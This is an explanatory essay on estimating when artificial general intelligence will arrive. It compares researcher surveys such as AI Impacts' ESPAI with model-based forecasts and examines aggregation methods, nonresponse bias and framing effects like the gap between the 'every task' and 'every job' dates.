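# Researcher surveys and concrete arguments as ways of estimating when artificial general intelligence will arrive

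## The question and the two ways of answering it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do the full range of human cognitive work. People estimate when it will arrive in two main ways. One is to ask many researchers for their estimates and combine the answers. The other is to derive a date from a technical argument, for instance about how much computing power AGI would need and when somebody could afford it. The two methods often give different dates, and they can go wrong in different ways.

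### What the dates are dates of

There is no single agreed definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", without specifying which work counts or how much of it is "most". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts the test batteries that psychologists use on people to produce a score on which 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. This standard is fairly exact, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of rival definitions, objects that it does not settle whether a system that performs only when prompted should count.

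Survey questions need wording that respondents can understand quickly. The research group AI Impacts, which has polled AI researchers in several rounds since 2016, uses two milestones, both defined in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines can do every task without human help, and do it better than human workers and at lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when the same holds for every occupation. For both milestones, respondents are to ignore work where being human is itself the advantage, such as jury service, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. The researchers polled in 2023 gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2047 but FAOL an even chance only by 2116, even though the two milestones sound similar.

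Transformative AI, unlike AGI, is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, described it in 2016 as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A system could do that without being fully general, and a fully general system could change very little for a while if the company that built it did not release it.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish between a capability first existing, its deployment in ordinary products, and its measurable effects on society. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across the sector. Software spreads much faster, so the lag for AI may be far shorter. Still, a computer scientist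 who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Even this study blurs the distinction by describing full automation of labour (FAOL) as requiring economic deployment, which survey respondents were told to leave aside.

### Timelines and why they matter

Suppose a researcher gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2080. These estimates outline a timeline, which is a probability distribution over the year in which a stated milestone is reached. The median is 2040, because the researcher thinks AGI is as likely to arrive by then as to arrive later or never. The estimates also imply a 40% chance of arrival between 2030 and 2040, a 40% chance in the four decades after that, and a 10% chance that AGI arrives after 2080 or never.

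A colleague who answers 2037, 2040 and 2045 has the same median but a very different view. The colleague sees almost no chance of AGI by 2030 and is almost certain it will arrive by 2060. A headline that gives only "2040" leaves out this difference. Headlines about surveys also tend to use "median" in another sense, to mean the middle value when everyone's 50% years are put in order.

The date matters because people would act differently if they knew it. Luke Muehlhauser's *When Will AI Be Created?* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013) recounts a 2009 conversation in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expected self-improving AI within one to ten decades, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought a few thousand years more reasonable. If Yudkowsky is right, people now alive urgently need to make sure that the event goes well, but if Aaronson is right, they can put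 other problems first. Timing also matters over shorter spans. Sarma and colleagues cite policy exercises from 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had.

### Judgement and calculation

In January 2023 the research group Epoch AI reviewed ten forecasts of AGI or transformative AI and sorted them into model-based and judgement-based forecasts. A model-based forecast is calculated with an explicit model from stated assumptions and estimated inputs. A judgement-based forecast reports what a person or group believes, all things considered. The forecasters may have studied every available model, but nobody can recalculate their answer from a set of assumptions and inputs.

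Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, the model that Epoch AI's staff trusted most, uses analogies with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, then projects when that much computation will become affordable. Its median was 2052. Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" use far less detail. Davidson treats the history of AI research as a series of failed trials and uses those failures to estimate how likely the next trial is to succeed. His median was after 2100. Among the forecasts based on judgement, the 2022 AI Impacts survey had a median of 2059, the forecasting website Metaculus had 2039, and Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong competition records, had 2043.

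When the staff weighted the forecasts by how far they trusted each one, the models together gave a median of 2089 and the judgements 2045. All of these figures are now out of date, but the gap is still instructive because Epoch AI concluded from it that people's overall views rested on a good deal of information or reasoning that none of the models contained. This could be knowledge that the modellers had failed to capture or, equally, a shared mood, and readers can't determine which from the figures alone.

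The two kinds of forecast overlap. Cotra's personal median, 2040, was classed as a judgement, although Cotra reached it by revising the assumptions of the same biological-anchors model. The weights that produced 2089 were also opinions, which other people might have set differently. In practice, the two kinds differ in how readers can dispute them. A reader who doubts a model can point to an input and change it, but can only question a bare judgement by asking how much the person who made it is likely to know.

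### Kruel's interviews

That last doubt came up early, over a project that one person ran by email. From 2011 to 2013, Alexander Kruel, whose username was XiXiDu, wrote to AI researchers and other experts and posted their replies on LessWrong, a community blog. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* reproduces the email, in which Kruel explained that he wanted to learn about "the academic perception" of AGI and its possible risks. His first question in the final version, though, was by what years the expert saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI that could roughly match or beat people, even if unevenly, at programming, engineering, mathematics and science. He asked the expert to assume favourable politics and economics and no global catastrophe.

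Kruel thus announced an interest in attitudes and then asked for a date. Estimate questions call for a year or a probability, while attitude questions call for a feeling or an evaluation, usually on a scale such as "agree" to "disagree". One questionnaire can include both. The AI Impacts surveys, for example, include questions about the year HLMI will arrive and about how much concern various scenarios deserve. An answer to an estimate question can also express an attitude. When Kruel asked for the probability that badly made AI would drive humanity extinct, the computer scientist Pat Hayes replied, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." His reply contains both an estimate and a verdict, and it is hard to tell which he reached first.

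According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, Kruel interviewed 37 experts. Twenty of them gave years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and their median answers were 2025, 2035 and 2070. Kruel's question set a lower bar than HLMI, since it named four fields and allowed uneven performance within them. Its wording also changed between interviews, and in June 2011 Kruel was still asking simply about "human-level AI". The 20 were not a representative sample of the field. Of the 27 interviewees whose predictions were detailed enough for AI Impacts to classify, 10 worked on AGI specifically and 3 were neither AI researchers nor futurists. MIRI complained in its review that enthusiasts for human-level AI were over-represented in this survey and in three others of the period. Most of the experts Kruel had written to by the summer of 2011 had not replied.

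### An attitudes survey

In June 2011 Kruel posted *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, an interview with a computer scientist who, by Kruel's account, hoped to build an optimal scientist and then retire. Kruel asked about risk and about how fast an AI might improve itself, but not about when AGI would arrive. Schmidhuber described the probability of badly made AI wiping out humanity as "Low for the next few months." Asked whether an AI could raise itself to massively superhuman intelligence within hours or days, he rated the chance as high over the coming decades, mainly because "some of our own work seems to be almost there".

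In the comments, AlphaOmega asked how useful surveys of experts could be when experts had been so wrong before. AlphaOmega supposed that a poll in 1960 would have put human-level AI at around 1980, and that taxi drivers would probably do better. jmmcd replied that Kruel wanted to find out whether mainstream academics thought AI was an existential risk, not whether it was one: "It's an attitudes survey, not a fact-finding mission." Zetetic defended the experts as forecasters, arguing that predictions of a technology should become more accurate as it gets closer and researchers discover the real difficulties. On this view, a forecast from the field's early years is weak evidence of how good one made forty years later would be.

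AlphaOmega and jmmcd were not really disagreeing, because they had different questions in mind. One is what researchers believe. Their answers are the evidence for that, even if researchers have a long record of failed predictions. A survey of beliefs can go wrong by reaching the wrong people or confusing them, but not because AGI arrives later than they predicted. The other question is when AGI will arrive. Their answers help with this only to the extent that researchers know something that bears on the date, and past errors are a fair reason to doubt that they do. jmmcd's reply was about risk, but it defends the years that Kruel collected just as well. However, if the survey measures attitudes, 2035 is a finding about twenty people who answered an email, and nobody should plan around it as a forecast.

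Only Zetetic took up the harder question. The argument that predictions improve as researchers get closer to artificial general intelligence is reasonable as far as it goes, and AlphaOmega's 1960 poll was imaginary. But nobody knows when it will arrive, so nobody knows how close researchers are. Researchers in 2011 could have learned a great deal about the difficulties since 1971 and still have had most of them ahead. Zetetic admitted wanting to see some data on whether predictions do improve.

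The same number is used to answer both questions, so a reader can mistake what researchers expect for what we should expect. Grace and colleagues caution in their own survey that experts' predictions are not a reliable guide to objective truth, and that experts in AI research may not be skilled at forecasting its progress. They still count those predictions as part of the evidence.

The same thread also contained a short example of the other method. A commenter named Daniel_Burfoot, who was on Kruel's list of people to write to, gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2050, 50% by 2150 and 80% by 2300. Burfoot measured progress in "fundamental innovations", advances comparable to information theory. If human-level AI needed three to seven of them, and they came once every 25 years, it would arrive between 2050 and 2150. After that, Burfoot expected the pace to halve.

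These inputs are guesses, but anyone can check what follows from them. At one innovation every 25 years, three take 75 years and seven take 175, which from 2011 gives 2086 to 2186. Burfoot's own dates require starting the count around 1975. Another commenter, paulfchristiano, questioned the assumption of a steady pace, arguing that the number of people working on hard technical problems was growing exponentially and that, as a first guess, research output doubles about every 15 years. Innovations would then keep arriving at a constant rate only if they became harder to find exactly as fast as the field grew, which would be quite a coincidence.

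The objection makes the estimated date much earlier. If innovation starts at Burfoot's pace in 2011 and that pace doubles every 15 years, the third innovation arrives around 2043 and the seventh around 2059, more than a century earlier than at a constant rate. But paulfchristiano suspected that the history of science would be a misleading guide to whether progress is accelerating, because people judge the size of an advance against the research around it. Great discoveries would therefore seem evenly spaced even if they were coming faster and faster.

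## How a survey of researchers produces a date

Surveys involve calculation too. In 2023, AI Impacts asked each researcher for a few numbers about HLMI, then combined them into an estimate for the field as a whole, 2047. Other analysts would have done some steps of that calculation differently.

Katja Grace has led AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 results do not appear to be out, so the newest published answers are from 2023. In October 2025 Grace still described the 2024 results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a long reply to critics of the survey's methods.

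### Collecting the answers

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues listed everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. They found email addresses for 20,066 of the roughly 21,800 people listed, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about AI risk would have no special reason to accept. In a trial, the team offered one group $50 and another group nothing. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, with a donation to charity as an alternative. After at least four reminders, 2,778 people had answered, or 15% of those the team could reach.

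The survey took only about 16 minutes because each respondent saw only part of it. Software assigned most questions at random to a fraction of the 2,778 respondents. Usable answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) came from 1,714 people, and 774 answered the question about full automation of labor (FAOL). Since chance alone decided who saw which question, the 1,714 should be a fair sample of all respondents.

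Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half received the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and filled in the years, and the other half received the years and filled in the probabilities. Of the nearly 18,000 answers to all the questions about milestones, the team discarded 555 in which the probability fell as time went on, because a milestone can't become less likely to have happened by a later date. When people wrote "never", the team entered 100 million years.

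### From 1,714 answers to one date

Three points don't show what a person thinks about the other years, so the team completed each person's timeline by fitting a gamma distribution to the answers. The gamma distribution is a standard family of curves for waiting times, with one number that sets the curve's shape and another that stretches it over more or fewer years. A computer tries different values of the two numbers until the curve passes as close as it can to the three points.

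The team then averaged the timelines. If F₁(t) is the first person's probability of HLMI by year t, F₂(t) the second person's, and so on up to n people, the group's probability is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The published median is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. It need not match the middle value of the respondents' own 50% years. Suppose that only three researchers had answered, and that their fitted curves gave these probabilities:

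| | By 2030 | By 2045 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 60% | 70% | 85% |
| Ben | 20% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Carla | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Average | 23% | 37% | 50% | 75% |

The three medians are 2030, 2045 and 2100, so the median of the medians is 2045. The average of their probabilities does not reach 50% until 2060, and Carla's forecast accounts for most of the difference. The median of the medians would still be 2045 if Carla's median were 2050 instead of 2100, but Carla's very low probabilities keep the average low for decades.

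The group date can also be earlier than the middle median. Suppose the medians stay the same, but Ana is 95% sure of HLMI by 2040, while Ben gives it 30% and Carla 25%. The average then reaches 50% in 2040. The same three medians can therefore produce group dates twenty years apart, depending on how confident each person is.

Averaging also blends each person's uncertainty with the disagreement between people. The group's 23% by 2030 comes largely from Ana's answer, while Carla thinks HLMI by then is out of the question. In the real survey, too, a minority who gave high probabilities pulled up the early part of the curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found in the raw answers that, among people asked for the chance of HLMI within ten years, the median answer was 10% and the average 18%. The published 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 therefore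 isn't evidence that a typical researcher holds that view.

### What other methods would have given

Adamczewski wrote this reanalysis for AI Impacts to find out how much the results depended on such choices. The alternative of averaging the years people gave doesn't work, because the few who said "never" distort the average. Among those asked when HLMI would be 90% likely, the median answer was 50 years, but the average was about 457,000 years.

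Another option is to take the geometric mean of the odds (for two people, the square root of their product) instead of averaging the probabilities. This gives more weight to extreme answers. If two people say 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average only falls to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. Adamczewski couldn't use this method on the ESPAI data without adjustment, because many of the fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100% in any given year, and one such curve can pull the whole result to that extreme. A version that capped the extreme answers came close to the published curves only when it treated everything below 10% as 10% and everything above 90% as 90%. So the ordinary average gives roughly what an analyst would get by distrusting all answers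 outside that range, which is odd because the survey asked half its respondents specifically about 10% and 90%.

Adamczewski chose the middle probability for each year. This makes the group look more confident, with lower probabilities in the early years and higher ones later. But Adamczewski had "very low" confidence that this was an improvement, and for HLMI alone the median year stayed close to 2047.

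The fitted curves mattered even less, although some were bad. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it often can't pass through three points. One respondent thought a milestone 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the fits extremely poor. Replacing all the fitted curves with ones that matched every answer exactly hardly changed the group result, apparently because most of the original fits were acceptable.

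Yet the reanalysis gives a headline median of 2073, which is 26 years later than 2047. Nearly all of that difference comes from pooling the answers about HLMI and FAOL, at equal weight, as two wordings of one question. Adamczewski's reason for pooling them was practical, since six of the seven academic papers that cited either result gave only the HLMI figure, so publishing two dates mostly let readers pick one. That is a fair complaint, but 2073 is a compromise between two groups of answers that are decades apart, and it would change with different weights. Adamczewski would rather drop the single year and report a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

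### Fifty years of polls

The earliest known poll dates from 1972. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported how long 67 British and American computer scientists thought it would take to build "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints the results as percentages, but the figures add up to 62, so they are probably head counts. If so, one person chose ten years, 17 chose twenty, 19 chose fifty and 25 chose more than fifty, which makes the median fifty years, or 2022.

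*Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) points out that scientists polled in 1972 put human-level AI further away than respondents did in almost every later survey up to 2015. The usual estimate in those later surveys was thirty to forty years. The 1972 poll offered few options, so someone who expected 35 years may have rounded up to fifty. Even so, its results are hard to reconcile with the common claims that early AI researchers were absurdly optimistic and that AI has always been twenty years away.

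Other groups have been more sceptical still. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College marking the fiftieth anniversary of the field's founding workshop there, 123 people voted on when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty said it would take more than fifty years, and another fifty said it would never happen.

In *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a 2009 conference for researchers trying to build AGI. They asked when AI would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. When some participants asked which version of the test they meant, the organisers steered them towards a one-hour conversation rather than a five-minute one. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* notes that people at such a conference are experts but are probably also unusually optimistic, because optimists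 are more likely to attend. When asked to imagine an extra $100 billion of funding, participants changed their dates by only a few years.

Müller and Bostrom tried to reach a wider range of people in 2012 and 2013. They asked about 550 people in four groups when there would be a 50% chance, and when a 90% chance, of machines able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median year for a 50% chance was 2040 among people who had attended AGI conferences in Oxford, 65% of whom answered, and 2050 among members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, only 10% of whom answered. It was also 2050 among the hundred most-cited AI authors, and 2048 among participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI. The overall median was 2040, the same as for the AGI group, which supplied 72 of the 170 responses. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted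 the conferences behind the two groups with the highest response rates. They also left out people who ticked "never". Only 4% did so for the 50% question, but more than 16% did for the 90% question, so the published 90% year of 2075 is too early to represent all respondents.

ESPAI improved on this in 2016 by inviting every author at two large machine-learning conferences. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed authors at the same two conferences in 2019 about a somewhat easier milestone. It asked when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. It also combined the answers differently, taking the median of each of the two gamma numbers across respondents and drawing one curve from those medians. Applying this method to the 2016 answers changed the date from 2061 to 2058.

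| Year of poll | Who answered | Milestone | Median | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | about 62 computer scientists | adult human level | 2022 | 50 |
| 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference | Turing test | 2040 | 31 |
| 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups | most professions | 2040 | 27–28 |
| 2016 | 259 authors (ESPAI) | every task (HLMI) | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | 289 authors | over 90% of economic tasks | 2060 | 41 |
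| 2022 | 461 authors (ESPAI) | every task (HLMI) | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 1,714 authors (ESPAI) | every task (HLMI) | 2047 | 24 |

These polls vary a good deal more than Müller and Bostrom suggest when they remark that predictions tend to fall "in 25 years or so" whenever one asks. Much of the variation probably comes from differences in who answered and what they were predicting, so the fairest comparison is between the three ESPAI rounds, which used the same definition. The predicted date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by thirteen years in about fourteen months.

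The jump came from a change in researchers' expectations, not from ESPAI's expansion from two venues to six in 2023. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four added venues gave almost the same HLMI date as the rest, within about three months. ChatGPT was released between the two rounds.

### Who answers

Critics of ESPAI have mostly complained that it misreports what researchers believe. They suspect that people worried about AI were more willing to take part, so the results reflect the views of a worried minority.

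When 85% of the people invited to a survey don't reply, the result can be far off if their views differ from those of the people who did. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave an average probability of 50% to HLMI arriving by 2047. If the people who didn't reply would have averaged 40%, the average for everyone invited would be 41.5%, and the date at which it reached 50% would be later than 2047. The survey's error would be 8.5 percentage points, or 85% of the difference between the two groups.

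In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace replies that ESPAI's 15% response rate is normal. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but it led her to expect only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A comparable survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025 got 4%. ESPAI's rate was therefore good for a survey of its kind, but its results can still be heavily biased if the people who answered differ from those who didn't.

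Grace and colleagues have some direct evidence on that question, from public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited. Most of these traits were not significantly related to the HLMI date people gave, but region was. People in Asia responded a little less often, and respondents whose first degree was from there expected HLMI about eleven years earlier than others did, so a perfectly balanced sample would give a slightly earlier date.

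A check on public information, such as employer and citation count, won't detect how much a researcher cares about AGI. For that, Grace relies on what respondents reported about themselves. Only 7.6% had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and 10.3% about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Enthusiasts may be over-represented, but there are too few of them to dominate the result.

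Grace's best reply concerns the survey's figures on human extinction. The median probability was 5%, both overall and among people who had thought little or very little about the subject. Those people are unlikely to have taken part because they were already alarmed. The FAQ does not include the same check for the dates, where it would be just as useful.

Some critics also thought that people had quit when they saw questions about extinction. Few did, since 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. Another 492 people, about 15% of those who opened the survey, left without answering any questions. They could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Others may have refused on principle. In 2024 AI Impacts let people explain why they were declining, and two of the twelve who did said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research.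 Twelve replies from tens of thousands of invitations are too few to show how common that motive is. Grace admits that the team could do more, for example by paying some people far more than $50 and comparing their answers with the rest.

Some people also suspect that the team might have shaded its results to suit its funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Grace answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 of it on reducing bias and then introduce bias on purpose. This argument won't persuade someone who already distrusts the team. They may be more reassured that the team registered its analysis plan in advance and published the anonymised answers, which allowed Adamczewski to reanalyse them.

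### When the opinion itself is wrong

Even if every researcher had answered, understood the question and reported an honest view, the date could still be badly wrong. The survey gives some reasons to expect this. Respondents disagreed too widely for all of them to be well informed. In Adamczewski's pooled analysis, a quarter of them gave a chance below 1% that all tasks or occupations would be automated by 2048, and another quarter gave a chance above 60%.

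The average of many poor guesses can still be good if the errors cancel out, but we don't know whether they do here. If nearly everyone underestimates how fast AI improves, the average will too, and a larger sample will make it more precise without correcting the error. The 2023 round had a narrower confidence interval around its average than the 2022 round, but Grace and colleagues warn that this reflects the larger sample, not growing agreement.

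Survey respondents may share an error that comes from their choice of career. People who expect AI to succeed are more likely to work on it, and people in general tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Sarma and colleagues list this selection among the weaknesses of expert surveys. Better sampling would not remove it, because even a survey of every AI researcher would include the same optimists.

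The evidence that it shortens timelines is mixed, though. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list that AI Impacts has kept updating, includes a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh in which AI experts gave a median of 2061 and non-experts gave 2039. Within ESPAI, neither years in the field nor number of citations made a significant difference to people's HLMI dates, although each comparison used only about 200 people. Still, if long experience taught researchers much about the date, one might expect veterans and newcomers to disagree.

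Grace would prefer a trustworthy quantitative model if one existed. She defends asking researchers by arguing that governments already act on guesses about AI when they decide to speed it up or regulate it, and that the pooled guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. This justifies consulting researchers when nothing better is available, but it gives no reason to treat 2047 as accurate to within a decade.

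It is also unclear how settled the opinions are. Zhang and colleagues went back to people who had answered the 2016 survey and matched 49 of them to their earlier replies. In a little over three years, this group's median had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the field's had hardly moved. With so few people, the shift could be chance, and Zhang and colleagues knew of no earlier survey of AI timelines that had asked the same researchers twice.

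## How much the wording of the question changes the date

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts got a date of 2047 when it asked researchers about machines that can do every task, and 2116 when it asked other researchers about machines that can do every job. A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by a change in wording that shouldn't matter. The gap between these dates is a framing effect only if "every task" and "every job" amount to the same thing.

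### Every task and every job

Grace and colleagues have found a gap of more than sixty years in all three published rounds.

| Round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier, while the predicted date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 28 years later. Whether researchers appeared to have become more or less optimistic therefore depended on which question they were asked.

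HLMI requires machines that beat human workers at "every task". FAOL requires machines that could "carry out the task" better and more cheaply in any occupation, where "the task" means the occupation itself. A surgeon examines patients, decides whether to operate, operates and handles complications. If machines do each of these better and more cheaply, it is hard to see what part of the job still needs a human. The surgeon also has to fit these parts together and change plans when something goes wrong, but those are tasks too, so HLMI covers them.

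FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI. In *Some survey results!*, an early discussion of the 2016 results, Katja Grace (2017) wrote that full automation is "logically required to be before HLMI". The later paper concludes only that HLMI seems to imply FAOL or to suggest that it is close. A gap of a few years might count as close, but a gap of 69 years hardly does.

No individual researcher contradicted themselves, because the HLMI and FAOL answers came from different people. But the assignment was random, so the two groups should have held much the same views. The curve-fitting isn't to blame either, since the gap is already there in the median answers that Adamczewski extracted from the 2023 data before any processing:

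| What the researchers were asked for | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The last row compares different periods because of a mistake in the 2016 questionnaire. AI Impacts has kept the mistake so that the rounds stay comparable. It makes the gap look smaller than it is, since respondents gave FAOL a much lower probability even with ten more years for it to happen.

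The 2116 date is also less reliable than it looks. Half the FAOL respondents gave probabilities only for dates up to fifty years away, and their median for the last of those dates was 10%. Everything after that comes from fitted curves. Adamczewski found that many of the FAOL curves were near 0% in 2080 and 2100 and many others were near 100%, while the HLMI curves were much less divided. So 2116 is roughly when the average of two opposed groups crosses 50%, and few respondents may have expected full automation around then. In Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, FAOL does not reach 80% until 2843, which is not a credible forecast.

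### Possible reasons for the gap

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Respondents may have read "full automation of labor" as a question about when employers would actually replace people, although the instructions were to "think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues made this mistake in a published paper, so some respondents may well have made it too when answering quickly.

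In *Do AI Experts Exist?*, the blogger and investor Peter (2017) tried to reconcile the 2016 dates by suggesting that some jobs might survive because of status or law. New Jersey's petrol station attendants, for example, still pumped fuel decades after most American drivers had begun to do it themselves. But Peter doubted that machine-learning researchers had such cases in mind, and decided that the explanation was wishful thinking.

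The answers about individual jobs support Peter's doubts. In 2016, respondents gave a 50% chance that truck driving could be automated by 2027 and surgery by 2053. If they had been thinking about adoption, they would surely have given surgery a later date, because regulators and nervous patients would have to accept it first.

Respondents may instead have understood "task" more narrowly than the survey team intended. A task can suggest something short and well specified, like translating a page, while a job includes vague, unwritten responsibilities. Grace similarly argues that the job of "math researcher" should take longer to automate than the narrow task of "math research". If the HLMI respondents were picturing narrow tasks, the 2047 estimate is for something less than AGI, and the FAOL answers are closer to what most people want to know.

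Respondents may also have pictured HLMI as purely mental work and FAOL as including manual work, which would add the time needed to build good robots. Robotics can't be the whole explanation, though. AI research is almost all desk work, yet by Peter's reading of a chart from the 2016 survey, respondents gave an even chance of automating the job of AI researcher within about 88 years, compared with 45 years for HLMI.

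The instructions also differed. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so FAOL respondents could allow for wars or other catastrophes that might stop progress. This difference could explain the gap only if they thought such a catastrophe very likely. In Adamczewski's rerun, FAOL has a 20% chance by 2051, and HLMI has passed 50% by then. Suppose that FAOL arrives by the time HLMI does, and that a disruption prevents both. The chance of avoiding disruption until 2051 is then at most about 20/50, or 40%, which leaves at least a 60% chance of a disaster for science within 28 years. Few respondents are likely to have believed this, or to have noticed the missing instruction without seeing the other question.

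The remaining difference is in the questions people answered just before. Everyone who got the FAOL question had first estimated when machines could take over four jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an existing job that they thought would be among the last to become automatable, and said when that would happen. AI Impacts asked about all jobs only after that. Someone who has just said that judges will become automatable in 2120 can't consistently answer 2050 for all jobs.

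Unlike FAOL respondents, HLMI respondents weren't prompted to look for the hardest case, even though it determines when machines can do "every" task. If this explanation is right, the FAOL answers are more careful. They aren't necessarily more accurate, because people asked to pick a difficult job may exaggerate its difficulty.

The sequence of job questions seems the best of these explanations, perhaps combined with a narrow reading of "task". The published surveys can't confirm this because the FAOL question always came with the job questions, so the effects of wording and sequence can't be separated. AI Impacts could test this by asking some people about HLMI after the job questions and others about FAOL without them.

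Peter's less charitable theory was that researchers tell people what they want to hear. Funders want to hear that AI will succeed within a researcher's career, and voters want to hear that their jobs are safe until they retire. He still found the size of the gap strange, and added that researchers might have so little idea of the date that they didn't notice how far their estimates had shifted.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

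Even when the milestone stays the same, the date depends on whether the survey asks for years or probabilities. In 2023, researchers who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, around 2040. Those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away, around 2057. The published date of 2047 comes from averaging both groups' curves.

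The two questions were about the same thing, so the answers should match. A researcher who thinks HLMI is 50% likely within 20 years should answer 50% to "How likely is it within 20 years?", but the median answer in 2023 was 30%. Grace found the same pattern in 2016, when the median year for a 50% chance was 40 years away but the median probability of HLMI within 40 years was again 30%.

The effect also appears with more familiar milestones. Adamczewski found that the typical researcher asked about 2043 gave a 50% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by then. When AI Impacts asked other researchers for the year in which that chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. The effect isn't limited to AI researchers, since Grace also saw it in trials with members of the public on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

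One possible reason is that a low percentage is an easy way to express doubt. A researcher who isn't sure HLMI will ever arrive can write 10% or 20% beside each year, but has to name a year or write "never" if asked when the chance will reach 50%.

There is some evidence that the fixed-probability format measures forecasting skill more reliably than the fixed-value format. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) had 1,147 people recruited online forecast quantities such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. Everyone used both formats in several surveys, and the team scored the forecasts against what happened. The correlation between people's performance in the first and last surveys was 0.58 with fixed probabilities but only 0.26 with fixed values. However, some people found the fixed-probability format confusing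 and gave answers that contradicted each other.

This is a modest reason to prefer the format that gave 17 years. But Zhu and colleagues tested how consistently each format identifies good forecasters, not whether it makes everyone's forecasts too early or too late. Their participants were also predicting quantities such as a currency's value on a given day, with plenty of past values to go on. A format that works well for those predictions could still give dates for HLMI that are far too early.

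### Percentages and odds

The largest known framing effect in this area concerns risk rather than dates. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw example probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then filled in the X in "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

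The follow-up changed both the examples and the format, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't show which answer was better, because a percentage sign may lead people to consider only whole numbers from 1 to 99, and reading about lightning may make them feel that a sensible answer needs a lot of zeros.

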